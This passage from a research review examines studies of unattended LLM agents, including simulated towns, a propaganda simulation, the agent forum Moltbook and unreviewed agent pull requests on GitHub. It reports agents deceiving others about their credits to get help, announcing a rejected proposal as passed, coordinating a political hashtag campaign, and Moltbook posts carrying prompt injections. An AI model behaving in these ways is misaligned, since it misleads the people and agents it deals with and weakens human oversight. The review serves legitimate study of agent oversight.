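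People and agents agreed that the GPT-4 stories were fairer but less interesting, though their ratings differed most noticeably on fairness. Vu and colleagues checked for a significant difference between the two groups' average ratings and treated the absence of one as proof that the agents matched people. With only ten raters, this test can easily miss a real difference. Similar averages also don't show whether the two groups would reject the same stories, which an operator needs to know. None of the five ratings concerned accuracy.

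Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put a model judge through a much harsher test in *Emergence World*, where they ran simulated towns of AI agents for 15 days. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to search the agents' messages, plans and diaries for deception, then checked each flag against the simulation's records of credits, votes and actions. The records confirmed 39 of the 81 flags as deceptions. Another 11 concerned experiments in deception that the agents had declared, 14 were wrong, and 17 involved claims that nobody could check.

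Several of the wrong flags were on agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. A judge that relies on wording can easily mistake a surprising truth for an invention. A second model would have a similar problem with the log agent, because it couldn't check from the finished summary alone whether there were really eleven errors. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the number with the log. Akkil and colleagues mostly checked the messages that the judge had flagged and treat their totals as minimum figures, so the results don't show what share of deceptions it missed.

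Model judges may also favour writing that resembles their own. Akkil and colleagues mention that their judge came from the same family as the Gemini agents it assessed, but they didn't measure whether this made it lenient. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), six models scored the same 18 agent histories, three from each model, on a ten-point scale of conscious experience. No model gave its own histories a higher average than it gave the other models' histories. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own histories the minimum score of 1, while Grok 4 gave Claude Sonnet 4's histories an average of 9.3.

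The judges differed mainly in how high they scored the histories. GPT-5's scores averaged 1.6 and Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. The question has no checkable answer, and each judge received the history as if it were its own past, so this wasn't a test of taste in writing. But it shows that the choice of judge can matter a lot. If the rule were to pass any score above 5, Sonnet 4 would have passed most of the histories that GPT-5 rejected.

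### Loops that feed on their own output

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied what happens when models work only from each other's output. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers ran 100 deliberately varied starting prompts at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, producing 700 chains of 100 rounds each.

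One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action. Its pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red. Across all the chains, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city scenes at night, a result Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music".

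The size of the changes from one round to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds. More randomness made each change larger but led to much the same motifs. The chains converged again when the researchers paired four image generators with four describing models and ran 40 chains for each pair. The describing model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how far the content moved at each step, and the image generator for only 0.2%.

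The figure of 12 needs some caution because the researchers chose it by a rule of thumb. Their method, k-means, sorts any collection into however many groups the user specifies. The same procedure gave between 14 and 20 groups when they analysed each level of randomness separately. Some groups are also broad, such as sports and action, or domestic scenes and food. The evidence for a marked loss of variety is stronger than the evidence that all the chains ended in nearly identical pictures. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may have favoured picturesque scenes, and Hintze and colleagues accept that the 50-word limit may have strengthened the effect.

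No chain included a person who chose or edited the pictures, so the experiment can't show that the lack of a human caused the convergence. Chains of people converge as well. In Frederic Bartlett's experiments, people who reproduced stories from memory gradually made them fit their expectations. Hintze and colleagues think human involvement would help because feedback between participants kept drawings varied in other research on communication through drawing. *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, a published comment on the experiment, extends the concern from visual style to the bodies of knowledge behind creative work. It draws on qualitative studies and doesn't test human selection either.

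The image loop also received nothing new after its first prompt. An agent that reads fresh log entries every half hour has new material to describe, which may keep its posts from drifting in this way. The loop is more like an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own checklist or condenses its own memory. The next section covers repetition among real agents on Moltbook.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested such memories over 50 to 200 simulated sessions of use, with six models and ten memory systems, in 400 runs. The sessions contained facts the agent would need later, some of which changed along the way. At intervals the researchers asked questions with known answers and scored the replies by rule, without a model judge. Accuracy declined overall as the sessions accumulated, at a rate that depended on the memory system.

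To locate the fault, they asked the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent used its own memory and its own search. In the second, an ideal search retrieved the relevant records from the agent's memory. In the third, the agent received the original passages. If accuracy recovers in the second condition, the agent's search was at fault. If it recovers only in the third, the agent had failed to store the fact properly. Errors that remain in the third condition come from how the model uses the information.

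Routine maintenance could also damage an agent's memory. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory, some agents lost facts they had kept until then, although systems that search stored records were almost unaffected. The researchers ran a matching agent without the replacement each time, so the losses can be attributed to the replacement. Agents also did badly on questions that required the whole history, such as how many times a value had changed, and got worse at them as updates accumulated.

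The experiment had no human reviewers, but one kind of error in it could get past a person who reads every output. Agents kept giving well-formed replies after the necessary fact had disappeared from memory, and someone reading only the reply would see nothing unusual.

### Agents with no task

A heartbeat often wakes an agent when there is nothing to do. Szeider tested an extreme case by telling agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran each of six 2025 models three times, for ten cycles per run. The agents had a memory store and could send messages to a human operator, but couldn't act on anything outside.

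The average run produced between 45,000 and 83,000 characters, depending on the model, or roughly 7,500 to 14,000 words. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 turned into projects. One o3 agent devised a variation on a search algorithm inspired by ant colonies and wrote a program to test it. The agent had no way to run the program, and looked for bugs by reasoning through the code. All three runs with Claude Opus 4.1 became philosophical inquiries into the agent's own nature. The other three models varied from run to run.

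Szeider's instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. He had no comparison group with permission to stop, so the experiment can't show whether the models kept producing text because of their own tendencies or because of those instructions. He also ran each model only three times, and where he reports a temperature setting, it was low, which makes repeated runs more alike. Operators can more safely conclude that a vague instruction to be active may produce thousands of words on a subject no person chose, and that the subject could depend on the model.

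The agents also had some human contact. They sent the operator an average of 0.7 to 8.3 messages per run, depending on the model, and he answered briefly. In one run, he questioned the connection an Opus agent had drawn between its own identity and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The agent conceded that it had preferred an attractive connection to a rigorous one, and turned to scientific theories instead. This exchange illustrates a kind of correction that a fully unattended agent would not get, though it is a single example and not a controlled comparison.

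### Fifteen days in simulated towns

Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI gave their agents far more to do. Each of five towns had ten agents, more than 40 locations, over 120 software tools, and access to live news and weather. Agents could publish blog posts and billboard notices, trade credits, and vote on rules. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions and differed only in the model behind the agents. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception.

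| Model behind the agents | Agents alive after 15 days | Public posts | Violent acts, thefts and arson, as a share of actions | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 249 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 281 | 5.3% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 18 | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 12 | 0.4% | 0 |
| All four models, mixed | 3 | 360 | 0.04% to 4.2%, by model | 12 |

The Claude town had no violence or theft but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told others it had no credits left and would shut down without help, when records showed it still had some. An operator who monitored only violence, theft and arson would have found no incidents.

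Some of the agents' public writing was about things that didn't exist. In the mixed town, agents approved a plan to create a new member called Lux, and the town's records marked the plan as carried out. Lux never appeared, but the surviving agents spent days preparing for it and published a letter of welcome. Another agent announced that a proposal had passed, 37 hours after the town had rejected it. The same town also produced more ambitious work, including a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions in which a Claude agent recorded four predictions for later scoring. Akkil and colleagues declined to use the figures from that analysis. Nobody checked all 360 posts, so the error rate is unknown.

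Agents built on the same model may be too ready to approve each other's work. In the Claude town, 98% of votes across 58 proposals were in favour, compared with close to 55% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues classify anything above 85% as rubber-stamping, though they note how actively the agents took part. But the proposals differed between towns and nobody graded them independently, so the Claude agents may have had better proposals to vote on.

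The researchers also argue that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of only Grok agents and in 0.4% in a town shared with other models. The second figure rests on only ten violations, nine by one of the mixed town's three Grok agents and one by another. The researchers ran each town several times and saw similar overall outcomes, but they report figures from one representative run per town. They also chose inexpensive models, so each company's best model might behave differently.

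All five towns ran without human review. Akkil and colleagues argue that continuous human oversight would slow agents to human speed and lose the benefits of autonomy, but they didn't test this. They could have added a sixth town in which a person read each notice before it appeared, then measured how many false notices the person stopped and how much the town slowed down.

### Agents running a propaganda campaign

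Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign's message and half opposed it.

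The researchers compared three versions and ran each one three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a strategy discussion every five rounds, and another agent combined their suggestions into a plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Strategy discussions | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
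| Share of operators' re-shares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | n/a |
| Overlap in what pairs of agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of original posts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Share of original posts on the network with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% | n/a |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | n/a |

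Naming the teammates brought the operators close to the coordination they reached through discussion. But most of that coordination was already present in the first version, where 82% of re-shares went to other operators. Better coordination led ordinary users to re-share the campaign's posts more often, but it didn't increase their comments or make the audience more varied.

*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), from the University of Southern California, presented this as coordination without human direction. A person set the goal, but no human directed the agents during the run in any of the three versions, which differed in how much the agents knew about each other. The experiment therefore shows that such coordination can occur, but not whether it is stronger or weaker than in a campaign run by people.

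Orlando and colleagues attribute the gain in the second version to the agents' knowledge of their teammates, and state that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination. According to their appendix, however, the prompt for that version added "explicit instructions for coordination", which may explain some or all of the gain.

Ballon reports that a later simulation with 500 agents gave consistent results, which partly answers the objection that 50 agents are too few. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told the university that automated campaigns are already technically possible, but that this work was only a simulation. The ordinary users were also language models, so their use of a hashtag doesn't show that the campaign would persuade real people. Orlando and colleagues also caution that using a hashtag doesn't necessarily mean endorsement.

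The simulation also cannot show how much such agents would publish if left to themselves. A random number generator decided whether an agent posted, re-shared or commented in each round, and the language model only wrote the text.

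## Scheduled and prompted posts on the agent network Moltbook

Moltbook provides a far larger sample of agent writing than any simulation. It is a Reddit-like forum with topic communities, threaded comments and votes that opened to AI agents in late January 2026. Humans can read it, but only agents are supposed to post. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion had spread widely, and people questioned whether the agents had written the posts unprompted. The programmer Simon Willison called the content "complete slop", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*.

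To add an OpenClaw agent to Moltbook, its owner installs a set of Moltbook instructions, and the agent then adds a Moltbook check to its heartbeat. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server at each check and works through it. It reads the feed and may comment or write a post of its own.

Owners can also tell their agents to post something immediately. In the first days strangers could post as those agents too, because the site had left its database open and anyone could copy the keys that agents use to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the exposed records tied 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human accounts. The forum therefore mixes scheduled and prompted posts, and nothing on a post shows which kind it is.

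### Inferring human prompts from timing

Li tried to separate scheduled posts from prompted ones by their timing. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat fires should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person is likely to send prompts in bursts and at odd hours. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean.

An agent that posts at gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours has a mean gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.4 hours, so its coefficient of variation is 0.1. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but a standard deviation of 6 hours, so its coefficient is 1.5. Li labels agents below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced, and treats those in between as unclear.

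The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents, from the launch to 10 February. Only 9,838 of the agents had the five posts that the method requires. Li classified 15.3% of these agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li measured the timing of posts but not comments, because agents can reply immediately when somebody mentions them.

These shares are sensitive to the choice of data. An earlier version of the analysis, which covered fewer days and required only three posts per author, classified 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. The later paper still contains many results from that first dataset of 91,792 posts.

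### What the two groups posted

Posts by human-influenced authors were concentrated in promotion and spam. One cluster consisted of 118 identical posts offering to trade upvotes, all from authors who posted at very irregular times. Li had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, rate each post from 1 to 5 for how natural it sounded. Clusters dominated by human-influenced authors averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for clusters that leaned autonomous.

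If the labels are right, human prompting was associated with worse writing on Moltbook. Prompting may not have caused this, since people with something to advertise had more reason to prompt their agents. Scheduled agents also produced material of little interest to readers, such as a cluster about claiming a crypto token called CLAW, where 64% of the content came from autonomous authors.

Li also looked for the first author to mention each of six viral themes and found that none was a clearly autonomous agent. Three themes (consciousness, a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism, and cryptocurrency) began with irregular posters. Hostility to humans began with an author in the unclear range, and the other two began with authors who had posted too little to classify.

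This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the originators could be classified and few authors of any kind counted as autonomous. Four classifiable authors picked at random would include no autonomous ones 29% of the time at the first version's rate of autonomy, and 51% of the time at the later version's rate. The search for originators was also crude. It looked for keywords such as "awareness" and "existence", and the first "consciousness" post it found was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

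Agents' frequent posts about "my human", one of the six themes, have a simpler explanation, since Moltbook's own instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A scheduled agent could repeat that phrase without a new prompt, and the idea would still have come from a person.

Comments were even more concentrated than posts. In the first dataset, four accounts wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments, or 32%. Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp appeared on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were a median of 12 seconds apart. Li concludes from this that one person was running all four accounts with a script.

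The 32% is a share of the comments Li collected, and the accounts' share of all comments on the site was probably much smaller. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, counted 4.4 million comments on 5 February. The 118,199 comments that Li dates to that day would be less than 3% of them.

### Why the labels are unreliable

Regular timing doesn't prove that nobody prompted an agent. An owner can write a post and schedule it, or send prompts at fixed hours, and Li acknowledges that a careful operator could imitate a heartbeat this way. Li also has no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted to check the labels against.

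Irregular timing does not prove human involvement either. A heartbeat fixes when an agent wakes, but the agent may decide not to post. If it posts with probability p at each wake-up, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores about 0.71, which Li counts as unclear, although no human has intervened. To score below 0.5, it has to post at more than three-quarters of them. A single long gap can raise the score further. An agent that wakes every four hours and leaves gaps of 4, 4, 28 and 4 hours between posts scores 1.2, so Li's method would label it human-influenced.

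Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in agents that humans were very unlikely to be prompting. They examined the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of their 40-day dataset, and classed 99 as irregular. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues take the pattern of bursts and pauses as a sign of automation, nearly the opposite of Li's interpretation. Their results show that a program can easily produce uneven gaps, although their test isn't a direct replication of Li's because they combined posts with comments and used a lower threshold for irregularity, 0.7.

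The length of the heartbeat is also uncertain. Li gives a minimum of four hours between checks, while the instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues reproduce set the interval at 30 minutes. Both may be correct for different dates, since the site changed its instructions several times. If agents woke every half hour and posted a few times a day, their timing would look almost random.

Other signs of human influence don't support the labels either. In the first dataset, authors with irregular timing posted more promotional and otherwise suspicious content, but in the larger one, Li found no significant association between timing and content markers (Cramér's V = 0.04, where 0 means no association). Li interprets this as evidence that timing and content measure separate things, but it could equally mean that timing doesn't measure human influence very well.

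Li's main evidence therefore comes from an outage. The site went offline on 31 January after the security breach and reset every agent's key before it returned. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people who prompted their agents by hand noticed the outage and reconnected first. Yet Li also reports that the autonomous share, which had been as low as 9.2% before the shutdown, later peaked at 47.9%.

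The two restart figures can both be true because they describe different groups. The first covers authors who posted in the opening six hours. The second is the peak of an analysis that recalculated the autonomous share over changing periods. Li attributes the rise to new authors with newly installed heartbeats, since an agent that has posted only a few times, on schedule, looks very regular.

However, the outage itself could have produced much of this pattern. Any agent that posted both before and after it has one very long gap between posts, and the procedure Li describes removes gaps shorter than a second but not long ones. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 20 normal gaps, has a coefficient of 0. Adding a single gap of 44 hours raises the coefficient to about 1.5, and a gap of 68 hours raises it to about 2. Returning agents would therefore look human-influenced and new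 agents would look autonomous, even if nobody had prompted either group. The reset also locked out both scheduled and prompted agents, so a quick return shows that an owner was paying attention but not that the owner prompted each post.

The length of the outage is uncertain. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the stated start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. A return at 13:25 on 2 February would fit the 44 hours, Li's count of 101 comments by the four busiest accounts on 2 February, and the burst of activity that Zerhoudi and colleagues found around 1 and 2 February. If the site did return then, the six hours Li examined began a day late.

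Li's collection of posts can't be complete, although Li describes it that way. Ayan counted 371,221 posts on 9 February alone, more than Li has for the whole fortnight. *Behind the Prompt* (2026), which released a dataset from the first 12 days, reports a site total of about 717,541 posts when the data was collected. A missing post merges two short gaps between posts into one longer gap, which can make an agent that posts regularly look irregular. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

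The 15.3% and 54.8% figures are therefore best treated as describing how evenly agents spaced their posts. The true share of prompted posts is unknown. Even perfectly accurate labels would show only whether someone had asked for a post, not whether anyone had read it before it appeared.

### Copied posts and unanswered comments

Some findings hold whether or not a human prompted the posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed Moltbook's first 3.5 days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of these messages. The most common, which opened with the complaint that "we are drowning in text", appeared 2,623 times. Other duplicates included advertisements for a memecoin and requests for money.

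Holtz reports that seven templates account for 16.1% of all messages, but the counts given for those seven add up to 9,639, or 7.5% of the total. The paper is still a preliminary draft, and the higher figure may include variants of the templates or be a mistake.

The copying was mostly word for word. After removing duplicates, Holtz compared pairs of the remaining messages and found that only 0.2% of pairs shared more than half their vocabulary. In the laboratory image loops, by contrast, content drifted gradually towards a few common themes. Scripts that paste the same text would explain the repetition on Moltbook better than agents slowly coming to write alike.

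Few of the comments led to conversation. Half of the posts that received a comment got the first one within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. Later studies, with far more data, found similar results.

| Study | Period (2026) | Posts | Depth of discussion | Reply links that the other agent returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 93.5% of comments had no reply | 19.7% |
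| Li, first dataset | To 5 February | 91,792 | 93.8% of comments answered the post directly | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | In 85.6% of threads, no comment had a reply | 3.3% |
| Ayan | 27 January–29 March | 2,194,643 | 93.4% of comments answered the post directly | 2.7% |

For comparison, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite rates of 22% to 60% for returned links on human platforms. They found that nearly 60% of posts on Moltbook drew no comments, and that 91.4% of authors whose posts did draw comments never commented in their own threads.

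Ayan found that 62.8% of posts were short strings of code that claim crypto tokens, which explains much of the lack of comments. A program outside Moltbook reads these strings and credits the agent, so the posts don't need a human or AI reader. On 9 February, the busiest day, these posts made up 96% of the total. Only 8.2% of them received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language.

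This changes what the site's volume figures mean. An operator whose agent can post around the clock to gain tokens has every reason to post as often as possible, and the totals count those posts alongside essays on philosophy. *Behind the Prompt* also found that 32.9% of the posts in its dataset had the same title and text as another post, and repeated token claims could account for many of them.

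The data don't support another of Ayan's arguments, that earlier researchers, including Holtz, found shallow threads and few returned replies partly because they mixed token posts with conversation. Ayan found a lower rate of returned replies among ordinary posts than Holtz reported, and Holtz's data end nine days before the token posts peaked.

The evidence is less clear on whether the comments related to the posts. Ayan scored the similarity in meaning between comments and the posts they answered at 0.182, against 0.117 for random pairs, and concludes that agents were responding to what they read. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a model trained to recognise arguments and found that 64.6% of comments neither supported, disputed nor rephrased the post. These findings could both be true, because a comment can be on topic without responding to the post's point.

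### One instruction file, thousands of agents

Agents that fetch their checklist from a central server can all change their behaviour at once, without their owners doing anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instruction files from 41 archived copies, then compared activity before and after each one. Firm limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, had an immediate effect. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until the site made it a step in the checklist.

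Votes would have given readers very little help in finding the better posts, perhaps because the checklist told agents to comment but for a long time didn't tell them to vote. On Moltbook, 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and a post's length and whether it contained a link were almost unrelated to its votes.

Daily posts fell by half after the site redesigned the checklist at the start of March, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to the redesign. However, they had no comparison group that kept the old instructions, and in Ayan's data the surge of token posts had already subsided before the redesign, so other causes may have contributed. If the attribution is right, one edit to a shared file affected volume more than the separate decisions of thousands of owners. A malicious or careless edit could spread just as quickly.

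Agents also read instructions in each other's posts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset covering 78 days, contains 9,247 posts with prompt injections, which are hidden or disguised commands meant to take control of an agent that reads them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts that exposed access keys and tokens. These findings don't show how many attacks succeeded or how many leaked keys worked.

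### After Meta bought the site

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, as Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026) reported. By then Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar. Ayan's dataset, which runs to the end of March, contains only 175,036 agents that had posted or commented. Schlicht's X account was linked to 2,328 agents, which *MoltGraph* (2026) attributes to maintenance and testing.

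Li wrote that Moltbook had largely wound down by 6 February, but the site kept running. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* shows no visible change in the volume of posts or comments around the date of the sale. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) counted 202,213 posts between 19 April and 3 May, or about 13,500 a day.

Cha and Kim found that only 3,479 agents wrote the posts from those 15 days, and the most active tenth wrote 78.1% of them. The median agent posted seven times, while the busiest posted 6,384 times, about once every 3.4 minutes. Many agents had dropped out by early March. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had been inactive for more than two days when the study's data ended, though an agent that posts twice a week could count as inactive by that measure.

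When there are few authors, a handful of accounts can make an opinion look shared. Cha and Kim used a language model to find posts that made strong claims about AI agents as a group, for example about what agents are owed or what threatens them. In their sample, only 26 of 227 authors made any such claim, and two of them made 44% of the claims. A second model confirmed only 38% of the claims it rechecked, so the exact shares are uncertain.

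## Code repositories after agents began submitting changes

Code repositories keep better records than Moltbook, where outsiders can't tell whether a person read a post before it appeared. On GitHub, where many open-source projects store their code, a change usually arrives as a pull request. The site records who opened it, commented on it, approved it and merged it into the project. If the change causes trouble, somebody may revert it (undo it with a further change) or repair it, and the version history shows which lines they altered. Researchers can therefore follow one piece of an agent's output from submission to repair, which is rarely possible with an email or a post.

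A pull request is only a proposal, so the closest equivalent to publishing unread text is merging a change that no human has reviewed. Repository records don't show what people read, because a maintainer can study a change closely and merge it without commenting, or click "approve" without looking at it.

In most of this research, a human requested the work. GitHub Copilot's agent starts when a maintainer assigns it an issue, a written description of a bug or task. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, takes requests through a chat channel or web page and can also pick tasks itself, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Both then work and open the pull request unattended. The studies are therefore better evidence about the effects of removing human review than about the effects of removing the human request.

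### Volume and acceptance

Much of the research draws on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Its compilers found them through the agents' account names, labels and other traces. Many studies use a curated subset of 33,596 from 2,807 repositories that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459, so an average over the subset mostly describes Codex. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) uses a sample from those repositories that runs from December 2024 to July 2025. Many papers published in 2026 therefore describe agents that are more than a year old.

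Whether projects accept an agent's pull request depends on the agent and the task. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), projects accepted 83% of pull requests from Codex and 45% from Copilot. They accepted changes to documentation and build settings more often than new features and bug fixes. People also tend to give agents work that projects accept easily. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code and found that developers used it largely for tidying code, documentation and tests. Projects merged most of these pull requests, but 45.1% of the merged ones needed further changes first.

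The results of comparing agents' work with humans' can reverse when researchers compare similar work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to files that configure servers and cloud services, and separated agents whose involvement was disclosed from those whose wasn't.

| Author of the pull request | Number | Share merged | Gap from humans in the same repository |
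|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 78.9% | n/a |
| Agent, undisclosed | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Agent, disclosed | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

Within a single repository, and after adjustment for size, tool and month, changes from undisclosed agents are merged less often than changes from humans. The raw merge rate is nevertheless higher for undisclosed agents, so they must have been more active in repositories that merge nearly everything, perhaps because the owner is merging their own work.

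Undisclosed agent pull requests outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1. A study that identifies agent pull requests by their labels would miss the undisclosed ones and could count them as human, which would make any difference between agent and human pull requests harder to detect.

A rejection doesn't prove that the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Projects were already wary of automated contributors before coding agents existed. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a 2021 study found that projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from humans.

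### How many changes no human reviewed

Estimates of how often humans review agent pull requests differ widely because researchers count different things. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, and only 1,249 (11%) had no human comment. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted recorded reviews in repositories that received both agent and human pull requests. They found that 71% of agent pull requests had a review, but other agents did most of the reviewing. A human took part in only 42% of the reviewed pull requests, which implies that about 30% of all agent pull requests had a human reviewer on record.

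Among pull requests that were reviewed, people took part in reviewing 47% of the human-written ones and 42% of the agent-written ones. The content of their comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for human pull requests. Projects apparently began by merging agent work without human review, then started to review it as they would human work.

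Agarwal and colleagues contrast this finding with a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. Both findings could be true, because the first is about whether a review happened and the second is about how thorough it was.

The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work receives more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Either way, she read the output, though she may have been lenient because she wanted the change.

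Self-review may also help explain why projects merge agent pull requests quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged them several times faster than human ones, with less discussion. But the wait for a first human review varies by product. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that Claude Code's pull requests waited longest, with a median of 12.6 hours.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, reports that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by humans. In 60% of the unmerged AI-reviewed cases it inspected, at most 30% of the automated comments were useful. Weak feedback may have led contributors to give up, but maintainers may also have ignored pull requests they never wanted, leaving software as the only reviewer.

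### After the merge

None of the studies covered here compares how often the same agent's reviewed and unreviewed merges later needed repairs, which would be the clearest test of review's effect. The closest evidence compares whole projects.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They tracked each added line until a later change altered or removed it, then classified the purpose of that change. Across projects, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of merged pull requests that had no review was associated with a 6% increase in the rate at which agent-written lines were altered or removed, relative to human-written lines.

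The plausible range for that 6% is almost zero to 12%. Xia and Miller chose this project characteristic and five others after exploring the data, which makes a borderline result less reliable. Together, the six characteristics explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The measure also counts changes made for any reason, and the review rate includes human pull requests. Review may prevent later repairs, or projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

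Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how soon people changed lines of code written by agents and by humans, but agent lines received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. The difference was small in absolute terms. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Humans made more than half of the bug fixes to agent code, and agents made most of the rest.

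*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how far such findings depend on method. The researchers followed 854,139 lines from 215 AIDev repositories and reran the designs of five published studies. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference within repositories. But the higher rate of corrective changes depended on how they identified bug fixes.

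Labels assigned by keyword agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their classifier scored 0.94 against one author's labels on 100 changes. Their 49% figure is therefore plausible but not settled.

Such a study can mislead if it treats every line of code as independent. When Rahman and colleagues did this for Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human-written code. When they accounted for lines in the same repository often changing together, only 3 did. A single clean-up can rewrite a thousand lines, and counting those as a thousand separate events makes a result look far more certain than it is.

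Code from the more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most comparisons. This doesn't necessarily mean it was better, since code that nobody uses or understands also tends to last.

Reversion rates also vary by agent. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the human rate. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which projects reverted Devin's pull requests more often than those from humans.

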